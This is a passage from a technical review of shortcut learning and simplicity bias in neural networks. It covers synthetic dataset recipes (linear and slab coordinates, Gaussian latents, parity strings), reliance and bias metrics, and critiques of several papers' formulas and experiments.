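The choice of test also affected how useful averaging appeared. Averaging eight networks instead of using one raised accuracy by 4.6 points on shuffled backgrounds and by 21.9 points on unseen ones. The thesis studied a single synthetic dataset, so it is weak evidence about averaging in general, but the difference between the tests matters for any dataset of this kind. Shuffled cues are better for measuring whether a network follows a shortcut, while unseen cues are better for estimating how it will perform on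 new material.

To tell following the background apart from misreading the digit, Hidayat also measured the "background-follow rate" on shuffled images, which is the share of answers that match the class whose set the background photograph came from. With eight photographs per class, averaging eight networks lowered this rate from 26.9% to 16.3% and raised accuracy from 71.3% to 88.4%.

The last pair of figures adds up to 104.7%. An answer can match both the digit and the background only on a congruent image, so at least 4.7% of the shuffled images must still have had a background from their own class. A random shuffle among ten classes would leave about 10% of them congruent, so even a network that ignored backgrounds completely would have a follow rate of about 10%. The 16.3% would then be only about 6 points above that minimum. Excluding congruent images would bring the minimum close to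 zero.

Hidayat acknowledges two other limits of the rate. It would miss cases where a network uses the background but doesn't give the background's class as its answer. And because it describes the averaged prediction, it can't show whether each network relied less on backgrounds or whether their different errors cancelled out.

### Sweeping a grid of both features

When the features are continuous, the designer can test many combinations of values instead of four. Hermann and colleagues use 30 evenly spaced values of the shortcut feature z_s and 30 of the core feature z_c, from three times the mean of one class to three times the mean of the other. They generate an input for each of the 900 pairs and record the network's answer. On a plot with z_s on the horizontal axis and z_c on the vertical axis, the boundary between the two answers is a vertical line if the network uses only the shortcut,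 a horizontal line if it uses only the core feature, and a sloping line if it uses both.

They summarise the plot in a reliance score:

reliance = (2/n)(|Σ ŷ sign(z_s)| − |Σ ŷ sign(z_c)|),

where n is the number of probes and ŷ is the network's answer on each one. They give the range of the score as −1 to +1 but do not say how they code ŷ. If the answers are −1 and +1, a network that follows only the shortcut makes the first sum n and the second 0, so its reliance is 2. If the answers are 0 and 1, the first sum is n/2 and the reliance is 1. The stated range therefore appears to require 0 and 1. Anyone who codes the answers as −1 and +1 should replace 2/n with 1/n, which gives the same score on a symmetric grid.

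As long as the network's answers agree with each feature at least half the time, the score is the share of conflict probes on which the network follows the shortcut, minus the share on which it follows the core feature. Congruent probes add equally to both sums, so they cancel. The network that scored 30% on conflict examples followed the digit on the other 70%, so its reliance on the digit is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

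Hermann and colleagues calculate the bias defined earlier by subtracting the optimal classifier's reliance from this score. For their data the optimal boundary is a straight line, which they estimate with linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for separating two bell-shaped clusters. In one of their settings, the core feature has a predictivity of 0.9, the shortcut has 0.85, and the two have a correlation of 0.6 within each class. The optimal classifier follows the shortcut on about 16% of the conflict probes and the core feature on about 84%, so its reliance is about −0.67. A network that used only the shortcut would have a reliance of 1 and a bias of about 1.67. This is outside the range of −1 to +1 that they give for the bias, because two such scores can differ by as much as 2.

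The designer should publish the plot along with the score, because the score leaves out information that the plot shows. A reliance of 0 could come from a network that uses both features equally or from one that gives the same answer everywhere. An evenly spaced grid also puts half the probes in the conflict regions, where correlated training data have few examples, so the score partly measures how the network extrapolates.

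*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* also defines a "shortcut bias", but calculates it from pairs of examples. Among pairs with different digits and the same vehicle, S_digit is the share that get the same answer minus the share that have the same label. S_vehicle is the same difference for pairs with different vehicles and the same digit. The bias of the digit relative to the vehicle is (S_vehicle − S_digit)/2.

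If the vehicle sets the label and the network follows the digit, S_digit is −1 and S_vehicle is +1, so the bias is 1. If the network follows the vehicle, both terms and the bias are 0. This score compares the network with the true labels, not with the optimal classifier, so it does not account for how much the training data justified relying on the shortcut. A paper that reports a shortcut bias needs to give the formula.

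### Present, dominant or in use

A network that fails every conflict example may have learned nothing about vehicles, or it may represent them internally without using that information. Researchers often conflate three questions: whether a feature is present in the activations, whether it dominates them, and whether it drives the output.

A linear probe can test whether a model's representations contain information about the vehicle, but digits and vehicles must be paired independently in the images used to train and test the probe. In the original training images, 0s always appear with cars, so a probe could appear to detect the vehicle by using information about the digit.

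The designer should also run the probe on an untrained network, because a high score alone does not show that the network learned anything about the feature during training. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) found in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* that a probe could recover a simple feature from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy.

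They also studied dominance. They trained a small network on strings of 32 bits to report two features through separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of one bit, and the hard one was the parity of four others. The network learned to report both perfectly on new strings. To measure how much each feature contributed to the activations, they reversed the direction of a probe and predicted the activations from the feature:

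R² = 1 − (squared prediction error)/(total variance of the activations).

The easy feature explained far more of the variance in the last hidden layer than the hard one. A plot of the activations along their two main directions of variation showed two clusters that corresponded to the easy feature, with almost no trace of the hard one. Yet the network's outputs depended equally on both features. A feature can therefore dominate the activations without the network preferring it in its outputs.

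Part of the difference came from the order of learning. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but remained. It disappeared when they also counted all the activity that depended on the hard feature's four input bits, since a network can compute a parity through different intermediate steps. The variance a feature explains therefore depends partly on when the network learned it and how the network computes it.

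To find out whether a feature drives the output, the designer has to change the feature and see how the output changes, as the redrawing tests do. Chew and Wang express the effect as a percentage. They replace the core part of an image with that of another image and sum the absolute changes in the network's outputs to get E_core. Replacing the spurious part gives E_spu. The core effect percentage is the average of E_core/(E_core + E_spu). In the earlier example, swapping a truck for a car changes the logit by 2 and swapping a 1 for a 0 changes it by 8, so the vehicle's effect is 2/(2 + 8), or 20%, even though the network gets every conflict example wrong.

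A network may learn a feature but hardly use it. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data, where the shortcut no longer predicts the label, can reveal such a feature, as it did for Vasudeva and colleagues. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) proposed this method as a remedy for shortcuts. But retraining changes the output layer, so a rise in conflict accuracy does not show which feature the original network relied on.

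If accuracy doesn't rise, the core feature may still be present in a form that one linear layer can't separate from the shortcut. Chew and Wang found a partial version of this problem in a ten-class set of joined images, where the photograph determined the label and the digit agreed with it 95% of the time. Retraining the last layer raised the core effect percentage from 69.9% to 81.6%, and conflict accuracy from 67.5% to 75.6%. A network trained with uninformative digits reached a core effect percentage of 95.6%, so the digits still clearly influenced the retrained network.

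Chew and Wang traced much of this influence to how the network combines information from different parts of the image. Its last convolutional layer produces 512 maps, each recording how strongly one pattern appears at each position. Many maps responded to both digit and photograph, but usually at different positions. The network then averaged each map into a single number, which mixed the two responses before they reached the output layer. When Chew and Wang replaced the average with a trainable weighting of positions, the core effect percentage rose to 95.2%. Conflict accuracy reached only 79.0%, so most of the remaining errors probably came from misreading the photographs rather than following the digits.

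## Building vector data from linear and slab coordinates

These tests are easiest to run when each feature is a single number, because the designer then knows where each class lies and how many thresholds are needed to separate them. In 2020, Shah and colleagues built such data from three kinds of coordinate, called linear, noisy linear and slab blocks. Every example has a label y, either −1 or +1 with equal probability, and each block generates the value of one coordinate from that label.

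Each block has a width B, the largest absolute value a coordinate can take, and a margin γ, which sets the size of the gap between classes. Shah and colleagues use B = 1 and γ = 0.1, so adjacent regions of opposite class are 2Bγ = 0.2 apart.

### The three blocks

For the linear block, the designer draws u uniformly between 0 and 1 and sets

x = y(Bγ + (B − Bγ)u).

Positive examples then lie between 0.1 and 1 and negative examples between −1 and −0.1.

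A k-slab block covers the same range with k intervals of equal width, which alternate between the classes. The k − 1 gaps take up part of the range, so each slab has width

w = 2B(1 − (k − 1)γ)/k.

With three slabs and a margin of 0.1, the slab width is w = 2(1 − 0.2)/3 = 0.533. The negative class occupies the middle slab, from −0.267 to 0.267. The positive class occupies the two outer slabs, from −1 to −0.467 and from 0.467 to 1, leaving a gap of 0.2 on each side of the middle slab. To draw a positive example, the designer picks one of the outer slabs at random and then a point within it. At this margin, the slab width falls to zero at k = 11, so a block with 11 or more slabs needs a smaller margin.

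The table gives distances from zero, with both sides equally likely. The last column shows the best accuracy a single cut can reach, which follows from the geometry.

| Block | Negative class | Positive class | Best single cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | −1 to −0.1 only | 0.1 to 1 only | 100% |
| 3-slab | 0 to 0.267 | 0.467 to 1 | 75% |
| 5-slab | 0 to 0.12 (¾ of examples), 0.76 to 1 (¼) | 0.32 to 0.56 | 68.75% |
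| 7-slab | 0 to 0.057 (½), 0.571 to 0.686 (½) | 0.257 to 0.371 (⅞), 0.886 to 1 (⅛) | 62.5% |

The fractions in the table give the two classes the same variance. If the negative examples of a 5-slab block were spread evenly over their three slabs, their average squared value would be 0.52, compared with 0.198 for the positive class. A network could then get many labels right from the size of the coordinate alone. Putting three quarters of the negative examples in the middle slab lowers their average to 0.198 as well. No such weighting can balance a 3-slab block, because its positive examples always lie further from zero than its negative ones.

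In the noisy linear block, a fraction 1 − p of the examples follow the linear rule. The remaining fraction p have values drawn uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1, regardless of label. A threshold at zero classifies half of these correctly by chance, so the best possible accuracy is 1 − p/2, or 95% when p = 0.1.

The paper's appendix swaps the two shares in its formula for this block, so that 1 − p of the examples fall in the middle. With p = 0.1, the best accuracy would then be 0.1 + 0.9/2 = 55%. The main text must be right, because the appendix itself gives the best accuracy as 1 − p/2, and networks relying on this coordinate reached about 95%. Anyone using the released code should also check how it adds noise, because by default it reverses the sign of the chosen examples instead of moving them into the gap, which lowers the coordinate's predictivity to 90%.

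### Putting the coordinates together

Shah and colleagues combine the blocks into four datasets, each with 50 coordinates by default.

| Dataset | First coordinate | Other 49 coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| LMS-5 (linear and multiple slabs) | Linear | 5-slabs |
| Noisy LMS-7 | Noisy linear, p = 0.1 | 7-slabs |
| MS-(5,7) (multiple slabs) | 5-slab | 7-slabs |
| MS-5 | 5-slab | 5-slabs |

To generate LMS-5 and test a network on it, the designer takes these steps:

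1. Draw 50,000 training labels at random, plus labels for a test set. (Noisy LMS-7 uses 40,000 training examples.)
2. For each example, draw the first coordinate from the linear block and each of the other 49 from a 5-slab block, with fresh random numbers for every coordinate.
3. Draw one random 50 × 50 rotation matrix W, multiply every example by it, and save it.
4. Train the network on the rotated examples.
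5. At test time, undo the rotation, replace the chosen coordinates with those of another random test example, and apply W again.

In step 5, all 49 slab coordinates should come from the same donor example, as they do in the released code. They then still all indicate the same class, and in about half of the test examples the linear coordinate indicates the other class. If each slab coordinate came from a different donor, they would mostly cancel out, making the test weaker.

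Each choice in the recipe rules out a possible explanation for the result. Every block has the same gap between classes, so a wider gap can't explain a network's reliance on the linear coordinate. The fresh random numbers make the slabs independent given the label, so they aren't 49 copies of one feature. The training set is large enough for a network to learn the slabs when they are the only features available.

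With 50 coordinates, a network that uses the slabs can place its boundary much farther from the data. Two examples from opposite classes differ by at least 0.2 in every coordinate, so they are at least 0.2√50 ≈ 1.41 apart. A boundary that uses all the coordinates can therefore stay at least 0.7 away from every example, while one that uses only the linear coordinate comes within 0.1 of some. If training favoured boundaries far from the data, the network would rely on the slabs.

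The rotation leaves all distances unchanged and mixes every feature into all 50 input numbers. Without it, one input number would contain only the simple feature, and a convolutional or recurrent network might treat that number differently because of its position. Shah and colleagues don't give a reason for the rotation.

The recipe doesn't equalize variance across coordinates. The linear coordinate has a variance of 0.37, nearly twice the 0.198 of a 5-slab. The linear feature is still the direction in which the data vary most after rotation, so a model trained on LMS-5 could rely on it partly because of its larger variance. MS-(5,7) gives a cleaner comparison because its two kinds of slab have almost the same variance (0.198 and 0.199). That is a good reason to keep it, although a reviewer of Shah and colleagues suggested using fewer synthetic datasets because they all share roughly the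 same interesting feature.

### Results when every feature is perfect

Shah and colleagues trained fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks with one or two layers. They used SGD with a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 256, and stopped after 500 passes through the data or when the training loss fell below 0.01.

On LMS-5, redrawing the linear coordinate lowered the AUC to between 0.49 and 0.51, while redrawing all 49 slab coordinates left it at 1.00. On MS-(5,7), the AUC was 0.50 after redrawing the single 5-slab coordinate and 1.00 after redrawing the 7-slab coordinates. The networks therefore relied on the feature with fewer slabs even when neither feature was linear and the variances matched.

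A fully connected network with 2,000 hidden units relied only on the linear coordinate, even when the data also had 249 slab coordinates. When the researchers removed the linear coordinate and kept the number of training examples the same, networks reached 100% accuracy using the slabs.

The result also held with four activation functions, with dropout, and with starting weights from a tenth to ten times the usual size. Adam and RMSProp, a related method, gave the same result as SGD. The optimizers may not agree on other datasets, since SGD and Adam gave different results on the joined images of Vasudeva and colleagues.

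Starting with a network that had already learned a complex feature did change the result. Shah and colleagues tested this at a reviewer's suggestion. They trained a network on 7-slabs alone, blended its weights with random ones, replaced a slab that the network did not use with a linear coordinate, and continued training. When the trained weights made up less than half of the blend, the network ended up using only the linear coordinate. Even with no random weights in the blend, it came to rely partly on the linear coordinate, though it kept some dependence on the slabs. The preference for the linear coordinate is therefore strong, but it depends on where training starts.

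### A worse feature that the network still prefers

In these datasets, a classifier that relies on the linear coordinate loses no accuracy on ordinary test data. In noisy LMS-7, a classifier that uses only the linear coordinate can reach at most 95% accuracy, while any one of the 49 slab coordinates is enough for 100%, so the optimal classifier can ignore the linear coordinate.

Shah and colleagues trained six fully connected networks, with one or two hidden layers of 100, 200 or 300 units. For each network, they tried 180 combinations of learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay, and kept the one with the best accuracy on separate validation data. A combination that led the network to use the slabs would easily have had the best validation accuracy. The search included the settings with which a network had reached about 100% accuracy when trained on the slabs alone.

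The selected networks reached between 94.0% and 94.9% accuracy on test data. Redrawing the linear coordinate reduced this to just under 50%, so the networks made almost no use of the slabs. Accuracy on the training data was between 98.4% and 99.9%, well above the 95% that a cut at zero on the linear coordinate can reach. The networks must have memorised most of the remaining training examples. Any one of the slabs would have been enough to classify both those examples and new ones correctly.

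A reviewer of Shah and colleagues' paper objected that one can always construct a dataset on which a learner biased towards simplicity will fail. This is true, so we can't use noisy LMS-7 to estimate how often such failures happen in practice. But the dataset's construction did not guarantee that the networks would fail. They could represent the slab rule, had enough data to learn it, and would have had a lower test error if they had learned it. Another reviewer found the result interesting for this reason, writing that one would expect fully connected networks to exploit the nonlinear features.

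There is now some evidence of a similar loss on natural images. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (Şirin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied images in which fine texture matters more than shape, such as tissue scans and fabrics. The networks relied mostly on low-frequency components, the parts that vary gradually across an image, such as shading. Removing some of these components from both the training and test images raised accuracy by up to 10% on ordinary test data. On CIFAR-10, where shape matters more, the gain was only 0.6%.

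The networks did better with less information, which Şirin and colleagues interpret as a simplicity bias that hurts performance on real data. But nobody knows the predictivity or complexity of the features in these images. Low-frequency components also carry most of an image's energy, so removing them makes fine detail a larger part of the input. The networks may have improved because the texture became easier to pick up, which would be an effect of availability.

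### A proof for a simplified dataset

To explain the preference, Shah and colleagues prove a theorem about a simpler dataset called LSN, for linear, slab and noise. Each example has d coordinates:

- x₁ = y, the linear coordinate.
- x₂ = 0 when y = −1, and x₂ = +1 or −1 with equal probability when y = +1. This is a 3-slab feature with each slab shrunk to a point.
- x₃ to x_d are random draws from a normal distribution with variance 1, unrelated to the label.

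The network has one hidden layer of h units:

f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ ReLU(wⱼ · x).

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The output weights vⱼ stay fixed at +1/√h or −1/√h, and training changes only the hidden weights wⱼ, which start close to zero. The loss is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)), so an example no longer affects the weights once y f(x) reaches 1.

The theorem assumes that d is large compared with √h log h and that the number of training examples is at least of order d² but no more than polynomial in d. With probability approaching 1 as d grows, a constant number of gradient steps then gives a test error close to zero and hidden weights of these sizes:

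- Linear coordinate: |w₁ⱼ| = (2/√h)(1 − c/√(log d)) + O(1/(√(dh) log d))
- Slab coordinate: |w₂ⱼ| = O(1/(√(dh) log d))
- All noise coordinates together: ‖w₃:d,ⱼ‖ = O(1/(√h log d))

Here c is a constant, and O(·) means "at most a constant multiple of". The linear weight is roughly √d times the slab weight, ignoring logarithms. If we split the noise bound evenly among the d − 2 noise coordinates, each gets about the same bound as the slab, even though the slab predicts the label perfectly and the noise coordinates don't predict it at all.

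In the first few gradient steps, each example on which a hidden unit is active (wⱼ · x > 0) pushes the unit's weight on coordinate i in proportion to vⱼ y xᵢ. For the linear coordinate, y x₁ is always 1, so every example pushes in the same direction. For the slab, negative examples give no push because x₂ = 0. Positive examples with x₂ = +1 and x₂ = −1 push in opposite directions, and these pushes nearly cancel.

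They fail to cancel only if the unit is active more often on one side than on the other. Let s be the combined size of the unit's noise weights and Φ(z) the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. With step size η, the average change in the slab weight is

(ηvⱼ/4)[Φ((w₁ⱼ + w₂ⱼ)/s) − Φ((w₁ⱼ − w₂ⱼ)/s)].

With 100 coordinates, w₂ⱼ typically starts at about a tenth of s. If w₁ⱼ is near zero, the bracket is Φ(0.1) − Φ(−0.1) = 0.08, and the slab weight changes by 0.02ηvⱼ. The linear weight changes by about 0.5ηvⱼ, 25 times as much.

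The imbalance then grows. In units with positive vⱼ, the linear weight soon makes the unit active on nearly all positive examples, whichever side of the slab they are on. By the time w₁ⱼ is three times s, the update to the slab weight has fallen to about 0.0002ηvⱼ. Units with negative vⱼ become inactive on positive examples, so those examples no longer change their slab weights. As y f(x) rises by about η/4 per step, it reaches 1 on almost every example after roughly 4/η steps. The hinge loss on those examples is then zero, so they provide no gradient for learning the slab.

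Several assumptions limit how far this explains the experiments. The proof covers a network with one hidden layer and fixed output weights, trained on a fresh batch of data at each gradient step. It follows training only until just before the loss reaches zero. With the more common cross-entropy loss, the gradient shrinks but never disappears, so the theorem doesn't rule out a network slowly learning the slab later. One reviewer of the paper by Shah and colleagues suggested that cross-entropy might cause the preference. The theorem shows that a network can develop the same preference under another loss, but not that it would do so under every loss.

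The spacing of the data also favors the linear coordinate. In LSN, the two classes are 2 apart along the linear coordinate and 1 apart along the slab coordinate. Shah and colleagues say that the result holds even when the linear margin is much smaller than the slab margin, but the theorem they prove doesn't cover that case.

The proof also requires d to be extremely large. One condition is d ≥ exp((8C/η)²), where C is a constant greater than 14. At least one step must fit within the 4/η limit, so η can be at most 4 and d must exceed e⁸⁰⁰. Proofs of this kind often use far larger constants than the effect requires, and the same preference appeared in experiments with as few as two coordinates. The cancellation plausibly explains those results, but the theorem doesn't formally apply to data with 50 coordinates. The later theory of Morwani and colleagues is also limited, covering only networks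 with one hidden layer as the number of hidden units approaches infinity.

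## Building vector data with separate settings for predictivity and availability

In slab data, a designer can't make a feature more complex without also changing its geometry. Going from five slabs to seven at the same margin also narrows each slab and lowers the accuracy of the best single cut. If a network then relies less on the feature, any of these changes could be the reason. Hermann and colleagues avoid this problem with a generator that has one setting for how well a feature predicts the label and separate settings for how easily a network can extract it.

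### Two Gaussian latents

The generator starts from two hidden numbers, or latents: z_s for the shortcut feature and z_c for the core feature. To make an example, the designer takes these steps:

1. Draw the label y, which is −1 or +1 with equal probability.
2. Draw z_s and z_c from normal distributions with means yμ_s and yμ_c and variance 1. Within each class, the two have correlation σ.
3. Turn each latent into a vector of 100 numbers, e_i = α_i w_i z_i. Here w_i is a random direction of length 1 that stays the same for the whole dataset, and α_i is the feature's amplification.
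4. To nest a feature, pass its vector through η_i random layers. Each layer mixes the numbers and then applies tanh, an S-shaped function that squeezes them into the range from −1 to 1.
5. Add the two vectors to get the input x.

The mean μ_i sets the predictivity ρ_i, which is the probability that the sign of z_i matches the label. The relationship is ρ_i = Φ(μ_i), where Φ(μ) is the share of a standard normal distribution below μ. A predictivity of 0.85 therefore requires a mean of 1.036, and a predictivity of 0.90 requires 1.282.

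The optimal classifier answers with the sign of

(μ_s − σμ_c) z_s + (μ_c − σμ_s) z_c.

With σ = 0.6, the weight on the shortcut is 1.036 − 0.6 × 1.282 = 0.27 and the weight on the core feature is 1.282 − 0.6 × 1.036 = 0.66. This classifier is right 90.7% of the time and one that uses only the core feature is right 90% of the time, so ordinary test accuracy would barely distinguish them.

Suppose the designer sets the amplification ratio α_s/α_c to 64. A linear classifier can divide its weight on the shortcut by 64 and make the same predictions as at a ratio of 1, so the optimum doesn't change. If a trained network relies more on the shortcut at a ratio of 64 than at a ratio of 1, predictivity can't explain the difference. Neither can complexity, because a single threshold on either latent still separates the classes as well as that latent allows. Experiments with amplification therefore measure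 the effect of availability, which is only one possible reason for a simplicity bias.

Random directions in 100 dimensions are only roughly perpendicular, with a typical overlap of about 0.1. At an amplification ratio of 64, the shortcut therefore contributes about 6.4 times as much as the core feature, even along the core feature's own direction. A linear classifier can cancel this out, but choosing exactly perpendicular directions avoids the problem.

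The other problem is that the shortcut's optimal weight can become negative. If the core feature's predictivity is 0.9 and σ is 0.6, this happens when the shortcut's predictivity is below about 0.78. The optimal classifier then uses the shortcut to subtract noise that the two latents share, so a higher z_s counts as evidence for the negative class. The reliance score described earlier takes absolute values, so it would not show this reversal. The weight stays positive as long as σ is below μ_s/μ_c.

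### What happened when the shortcut was easier to extract

Hermann and colleagues trained networks on 3,200 examples, with 1,000 more for validation. Their default network was fully connected, with a depth of 8, a width of 128 and ReLU units. They trained it for 100 passes through the data using SGD and squared error, and averaged the results over ten runs. They fixed the core feature's predictivity at 0.9.

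When the two features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on whichever had the larger amplification. If the shortcut was amplified enough, they relied on it too heavily even when it was less predictive. The pattern held when the correlation between the latents was 0.4 or 0.8 instead of 0.6.

One of the trained networks had a shortcut bias of 0.53, but what this means depends on the optimal reliance. If both features have a predictivity of 0.9, the optimal reliance is 0, so the network follows the shortcut on about 77% of conflict probes. If the shortcut's predictivity is 0.85, the optimal reliance is the −0.67 calculated earlier, so the network's reliance would be −0.14, and it would still follow the core feature on 57% of conflict probes. A positive bias shows that a network uses the shortcut more than is optimal, but the shortcut may still influence it less than the core feature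 does.

To test the effect of architecture, Hermann and colleagues held the ratio at 64 and the shortcut's predictivity at 0.85 and varied the size of the network. Deeper networks had a larger bias. The researchers then compared activation functions in a network of depth 2, with equally predictive features and a ratio of 32. ReLU and tanh units both produced a larger bias than linear units. A single hidden layer of ReLU units was enough to produce a clear bias, while linear networks stayed relatively close to the optimum.

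Hermann and colleagues tested nesting in a separate experiment. They gave both features the same amplification and kept the shortcut at the shallowest embedding, while varying the number of random layers applied to the core feature. The networks relied more on the shallow feature than on the deeply nested one. The results average only three runs, and the researchers calculated the optimum from the latents because a linear method can't undo the nesting.

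The number of layers sets only an upper limit on a nested feature's difficulty, and the true difficulty here may be much lower. Because the random layers have no bias terms, flipping the sign of z_c flips the sign of every number in its embedding, at any depth. The label depends only on the sign of z_c, which a linear classifier might still recover fairly well, so the designer should check linear accuracy before treating five layers as harder than two.

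### The kernel argument for a bias in ReLU networks

Hermann and colleagues also give a theoretical explanation based on the neural tangent kernel, the table of training influences introduced earlier. They consider very wide networks with one hidden layer and assume that the latents vary so little within each class that each class is effectively a single point. The positive class is at m = (α_sμ_s, α_cμ_c) and the negative class is at −m.

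They then measure how much the network's output pattern changes when they rescale one feature. In a linear network, the kernel has only one pattern with a nonzero eigenvalue, and that pattern's value at x is proportional to m · x. Rescaling a feature multiplies the whole output by a constant. Their measure ignores constant factors, so neither feature affects it and the network shows no bias.

The exact ReLU kernel is harder to work with, so the analysis replaces part of it with a quadratic approximation, (815/3072)(1 + u)², where u is the cosine of the angle between two inputs. The resulting kernel has two patterns. One is the same as in the linear network, and the other has equal values at x and −x. Rescaling a feature changes the mixture of the two patterns, so the output pattern can change.

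To compare the features, they differentiate the similarity between the old and new outputs with respect to each feature's scale. The first eight derivatives have the same size for both features. The ninth differs by

5670 (m_s m_c)⁸ (m_s² − m_c²) / ‖m‖¹⁸.

This is positive when α_sμ_s exceeds α_cμ_c. With predictivities of 0.85 and 0.90, the theory predicts a bias towards the shortcut when the amplification ratio is above 1.282/1.036, or about 1.24.

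The calculation does not fully support the paper's claim that shortcut bias is an inevitable consequence of nonlinear architectures. When each class is a single point, the two features never disagree, so μ measures only the distance between the classes, not how often a feature is right. The sign of the ninth derivative is also an ambiguous measure of reliance, because under the formula, shrinking the dominant feature changes the output more than shrinking the other feature does, but enlarging the dominant feature changes the output less than enlarging the other.

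The result also depends on coding the labels as 0 and 1, as the proof does, although the generator uses −1 and +1. With −1 and +1, the two classes' contributions to the symmetric pattern cancel and only the linear pattern remains, so the same calculation gives no bias for ReLU networks either. The experiments are therefore much better evidence for the bias than the theorem.

### Parities of adjustable length

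Amplification doesn't change the rule that links a feature to the label. To vary the complexity of that rule, Paren uses the parity features introduced earlier, in which the label depends on a hidden half of a string of d bits. The label is −1 if the number of ones among the hidden bits is even and +1 if it is odd. Suppose d is 4 and the hidden bits are the first and third. The string 1011 has two ones in those positions, so its label is −1. Changing the third bit reverses the label, while changing the second has no effect.

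The string's length sets the complexity, and a separate noise setting controls predictivity. To generate an example with several features, the designer takes these steps:

1. Draw one label.
2. For each feature, draw a string at random from those whose parity matches the label.
3. With probability 1 − ρ, where ρ is the feature's predictivity, reverse one of the string's hidden bits. Its parity now indicates the wrong label.
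4. Pad the strings to the same length with a neutral value and join them.

Paren defines the noise as a flipped label but generates it by flipping a bit. The two are equivalent with one feature, but with several, the flip has to be in the string because changing the label would affect all the features at once. Replacing the string with a random one would also give the wrong predictivity, since half the random strings would have the right parity by chance.

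Lengthening the string adds both hidden bits and irrelevant ones. Paren also reports results with four hidden bits among 14 to 20, where adding irrelevant bits usually had a smaller effect, most noticeable when data were limited. To separate the two effects, a designer should set the number of hidden bits and the string length independently.

### Multilayer perceptrons and transformers on parity data

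The comparison used a three-layer perceptron and a small GPT-style transformer with three blocks. Paren deliberately left their sizes unmatched, because no single measure (parameters, computation or memory) gives a clearly fair comparison. Instead, it used sizes chosen so that both models would succeed on some lengths and fail on others. The results therefore describe these two models with their own training settings, and can't isolate the effect of attention.

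Both models learned a noiseless 16-bit parity from 8,000 examples. With 80,000 examples and the same 10,000 training steps, the perceptron could reliably learn a 22-bit parity, but the transformer did worse. The table shows the transformer's average accuracy on an 18-bit parity, first with 10,000 steps and then with steps proportional to the number of examples.

| Training examples | 10,000 steps: training | 10,000 steps: test | Scaled number of steps | Scaled: test |
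|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% | 53.7% | 3,000 | 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% | 10,000 | 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% | 54.9% | 30,000 | 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% | 100,000 | 100% |
| 240,000 | – | – | 300,000 | 100% |
| New examples at every step | 50.0% | 50.0% | – | – |

With 2,400 examples and 10,000 steps, the transformer memorised the training set. With 80,000 examples and the same number of steps, it couldn't fit even the training set. Increasing the number of steps until each example had about 320 passes removed the problem at this length. A fixed training budget can therefore make a feature look unlearnable when the network only needs more steps.

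In the row for 8,000 examples, both budgets give the same number of steps, but the test accuracies differ by five points, so small differences elsewhere in the table mean little. The averages could also combine very different outcomes. For example, five runs would average 70% if two networks solved the parity and three stayed at chance. Reporting how many runs succeeded would show whether this happened.

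Paren argues that more varied data still slow the transformer down when the number of steps is scaled. At 22 bits, training accuracy was 90.4% with 24,000 examples but only 77.1% with 240,000. Test accuracy, however, was higher with the larger dataset, at 70.2% compared with 59.7%. The network with less data seems to have memorised more of its examples, so its higher training accuracy is weak evidence that it was learning the parity faster.

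The perceptron did worse than the transformer on noisy parities because it often memorised the mislabelled examples. On long parities, as noted earlier, the perceptron did better, so asking which model has the stronger simplicity bias may be too coarse.

The experiments with two features varied one parity's length from 6 to 12 bits and its predictivity from 50% to 100%, while the other parity stayed at 8 bits and 85%. With at least 80,000 examples, both models learned to use the more predictive feature in every case, although the transformer trained on the scaled budget and the perceptron for only 10,000 steps. In this range of lengths, any preference for the shorter parity disappeared with enough data.

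Adding more weak features made the task harder. Paren combined five short parities, each 60% predictive, with one that was fully predictive. If the weak features err independently, a majority vote among them is right only 68% of the time. With 8,000 examples, both models fitted the training set almost perfectly but struggled to use the strong feature once it had 10 bits or more. When the weak features had only two bits each, the models didn't struggle until the strong feature reached 14 bits. Both had learned a 16-bit parity from as many examples when it was the only feature.

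The much longer input may account for part of this apparently large effect of the shortcuts, because it gave the models more bits to search through. A better control would keep the five weak strings and lower their predictivity to 50%. Any remaining difficulty would then come from the longer input.

When every batch contained new examples, the perceptron improved, but the transformer often did worse than with 8,000 examples, even after 100,000 steps. It couldn't memorise examples it saw only once, and Paren suggests that the transformer struggles to learn anything when no simple function predicts the label well.

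A final dataset prevented the models from combining weak features by vote. It had five parities of increasing length and predictivity, from 4 bits and 60% to 12 bits and 100%, and a weaker feature was always wrong when a stronger one was. This makes accuracy easier to interpret, because a network that has not memorised anything can score above 80% only by using one of the two longest parities. No model came close to 100%. With 8,000 examples, a small transformer did best at about 78%, while perceptrons did better on larger training sets.

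### Measuring how a shortcut delays the core feature

In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) put a shortcut and a core feature in separate parts of one string and add irrelevant bits. The core feature always gives the right label, and the shortcut agrees with that label in a fraction λ of the examples. The designer chooses λ and the number of bits in each feature.

They trained a network with 100 hidden units on a continuous supply of new examples and recorded how long it took to learn the core feature. Learning took longer when the shortcut was simpler or λ was higher, and even a shortcut almost as complex as the core feature slowed it. But the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even when λ was 0.99.

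Their analysis gives a reason for both the delay and the eventual success. At the start of training, the gradient favours the shorter parity. For a 4-bit shortcut and a 10-bit core feature in a string of n bits, this advantage grows in proportion to n³. Once the network has learned how much to trust the shortcut, most examples have a low loss and contribute little to the gradient. The examples where the shortcut is wrong contribute more, but they are rare. Together, these effects multiply the gradient for learning the core feature by

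4λ(1 − λ).

The factor is 1 when λ is 0.5, 0.36 when λ is 0.9 and about 0.04 when λ is 0.99, so learning slows down but doesn't stop. As λ approaches 1, the factor approaches 0, which fits Shah and colleagues' finding that networks ignored the slabs when the linear coordinate was perfectly predictive. The derivation assumes that one part of the network has already learned the shortcut and that the rest outputs almost nothing, so it doesn't describe training from start to finish.

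Qiu and colleagues also use staircase features, which networks can learn one step at a time. With bits written as −1 and +1, the feature is +1 if

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂…x_d ≥ 0,

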